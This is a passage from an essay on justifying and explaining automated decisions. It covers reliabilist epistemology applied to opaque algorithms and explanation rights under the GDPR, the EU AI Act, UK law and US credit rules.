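In epistemology, *reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Reliabilists therefore think that people can be justified in believing a result without having reasons for the particular case. For a reliabilist, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a bus outside, even if they know nothing about how eyes work.

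Juan Manuel Durán and colleagues have applied this to computers. Their evidence that a program is reliable includes tests that it does what its designers specified and matches known data, checks that small changes in assumptions don't greatly change its results, expert judgement, and a history of successes and failures. In a 2021 paper on medical AI, Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that such evidence can justify trust in an opaque algorithm's results. If so, a doctor may believe a diagnosis without knowing which features led to it, just as doctors trust paracetamol without knowing exactly how it works.

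The evidence definition also relies on track records, as in the council's premise that it had overpaid 38% of earlier claims with the same score. If the score alone supports the conclusion, a reliabilist can fairly ask what the list of the tenant's features adds to that premise.

One answer is that a record describes a group, and the person may belong to a smaller group for which the process works badly. Suppose agency workers make 5% of claims, and a model is right on 60% of their claims and 97% of all others. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 95%, but that figure gives an agency worker no reason to trust the result. The council could measure accuracy for agency workers separately, but it can't do so for every combination of circumstances, and some groups are too small to test. If the letter lists frequent changes of employer among the features that counted, the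 tenant can notice that such changes are normal in agency work.

A tenant who is told only that "our system is right 95% of the time" also has nothing to dispute except the statistic. They might well accept the statistic, and the decision about them could still be wrong.

Durán and Jongsma regard justified belief in a result as necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to be justified in acting on it. They also call for deliberation about what is desirable, so they don't treat reliability alone as settling what to do. Leslie agrees with them on this but disagrees about whether the belief itself needs reasons specific to the case. Such reasons seem less necessary for a scan that the hospital can follow up with a biopsy than for a benefit claim, where the tenant may hold the only information that would correct the error.

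### European data protection law

Lawmakers have mostly asked for less than these theories would require. The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the British guidance quotes, comes from Article 15 of the GDPR. Where a solely automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 22 adds safeguards, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

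The European Union's Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, judged her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient. The agency provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

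CK went to court again, and the Viennese judges appointed an expert. The expert's minimum was a demanding one:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

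The Court of Justice took a different approach, holding that the person may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, as quoted in *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the agency must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of their data the system used. A complex formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

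This requires the agency to give the causes in a form that people can use. The words "actually applied" exclude a justification that the agency composed afterwards from other facts. But the agency does not have to show that the causes were evidence. If CK's address lowered her score, Article 15 entitles her to learn that, but does not expressly entitle her to learn whether people at such addresses pay their telephone bills less often.

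Article 22 also restricts the grounds for a decision. It forbids solely automated decisions based on special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, even when those data predict the outcome well. Such decisions are allowed only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, and both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

Tajouri and colleagues object that the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, which are rare. The Court had already narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

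### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of the decisions that people make with a model's help. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including many that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

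Tajouri and colleagues observe that the Act never defines "explanation" or frames its duties in terms of justification. They count Article 86 among the enforcement measures, but this overlooks the right it creates. That right is mainly to reasons, with some information about causes. "The main elements of the decision" could include an officer's grounds for following the score, which Article 15 of the GDPR might not cover. A council in an EU country could probably comply by naming the out-of-date record and its policy of suspending high-scoring claims. Article 86 does not expressly require the council to provide audit results or defend the policy.

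Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in this annex. The proposal did not name Article 86, but it covered the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right has little practical effect without those rules.

### British and American rules

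The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. They permit solely automated decisions more widely than before, with tighter limits where the data are sensitive. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must give them information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

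The council's automatic suspension would qualify, since an officer looks at the claim only afterwards. "Information about" a decision is vague and could mean causes or reasons, so it does not clearly require evidence. The tenant can also still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling when they interpret that phrase, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice gave it after Britain had left the EU. As in the EU, the opportunity to contest a decision puts pressure on an organisation to justify it but does not expressly require a justification.

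The American rules on credit are older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and a statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, a lender who bases a refusal on a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and must include every principal reason. A bank would therefore break the rule if it cited "employment stability" when its model did not score it.

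The commentary suggests that a lender could choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These two comparisons can produce different lists, just as feature attributions can differ when the baseline changes. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

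The Act's "reasons" are in practice causes. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary's clearest example is the age of the applicant's car. If that was an actual reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender may have statistics that connect the two, and if it scores the applicant's own age, its system must be statistically sound. But the notice of refusal does not have to include this evidence.
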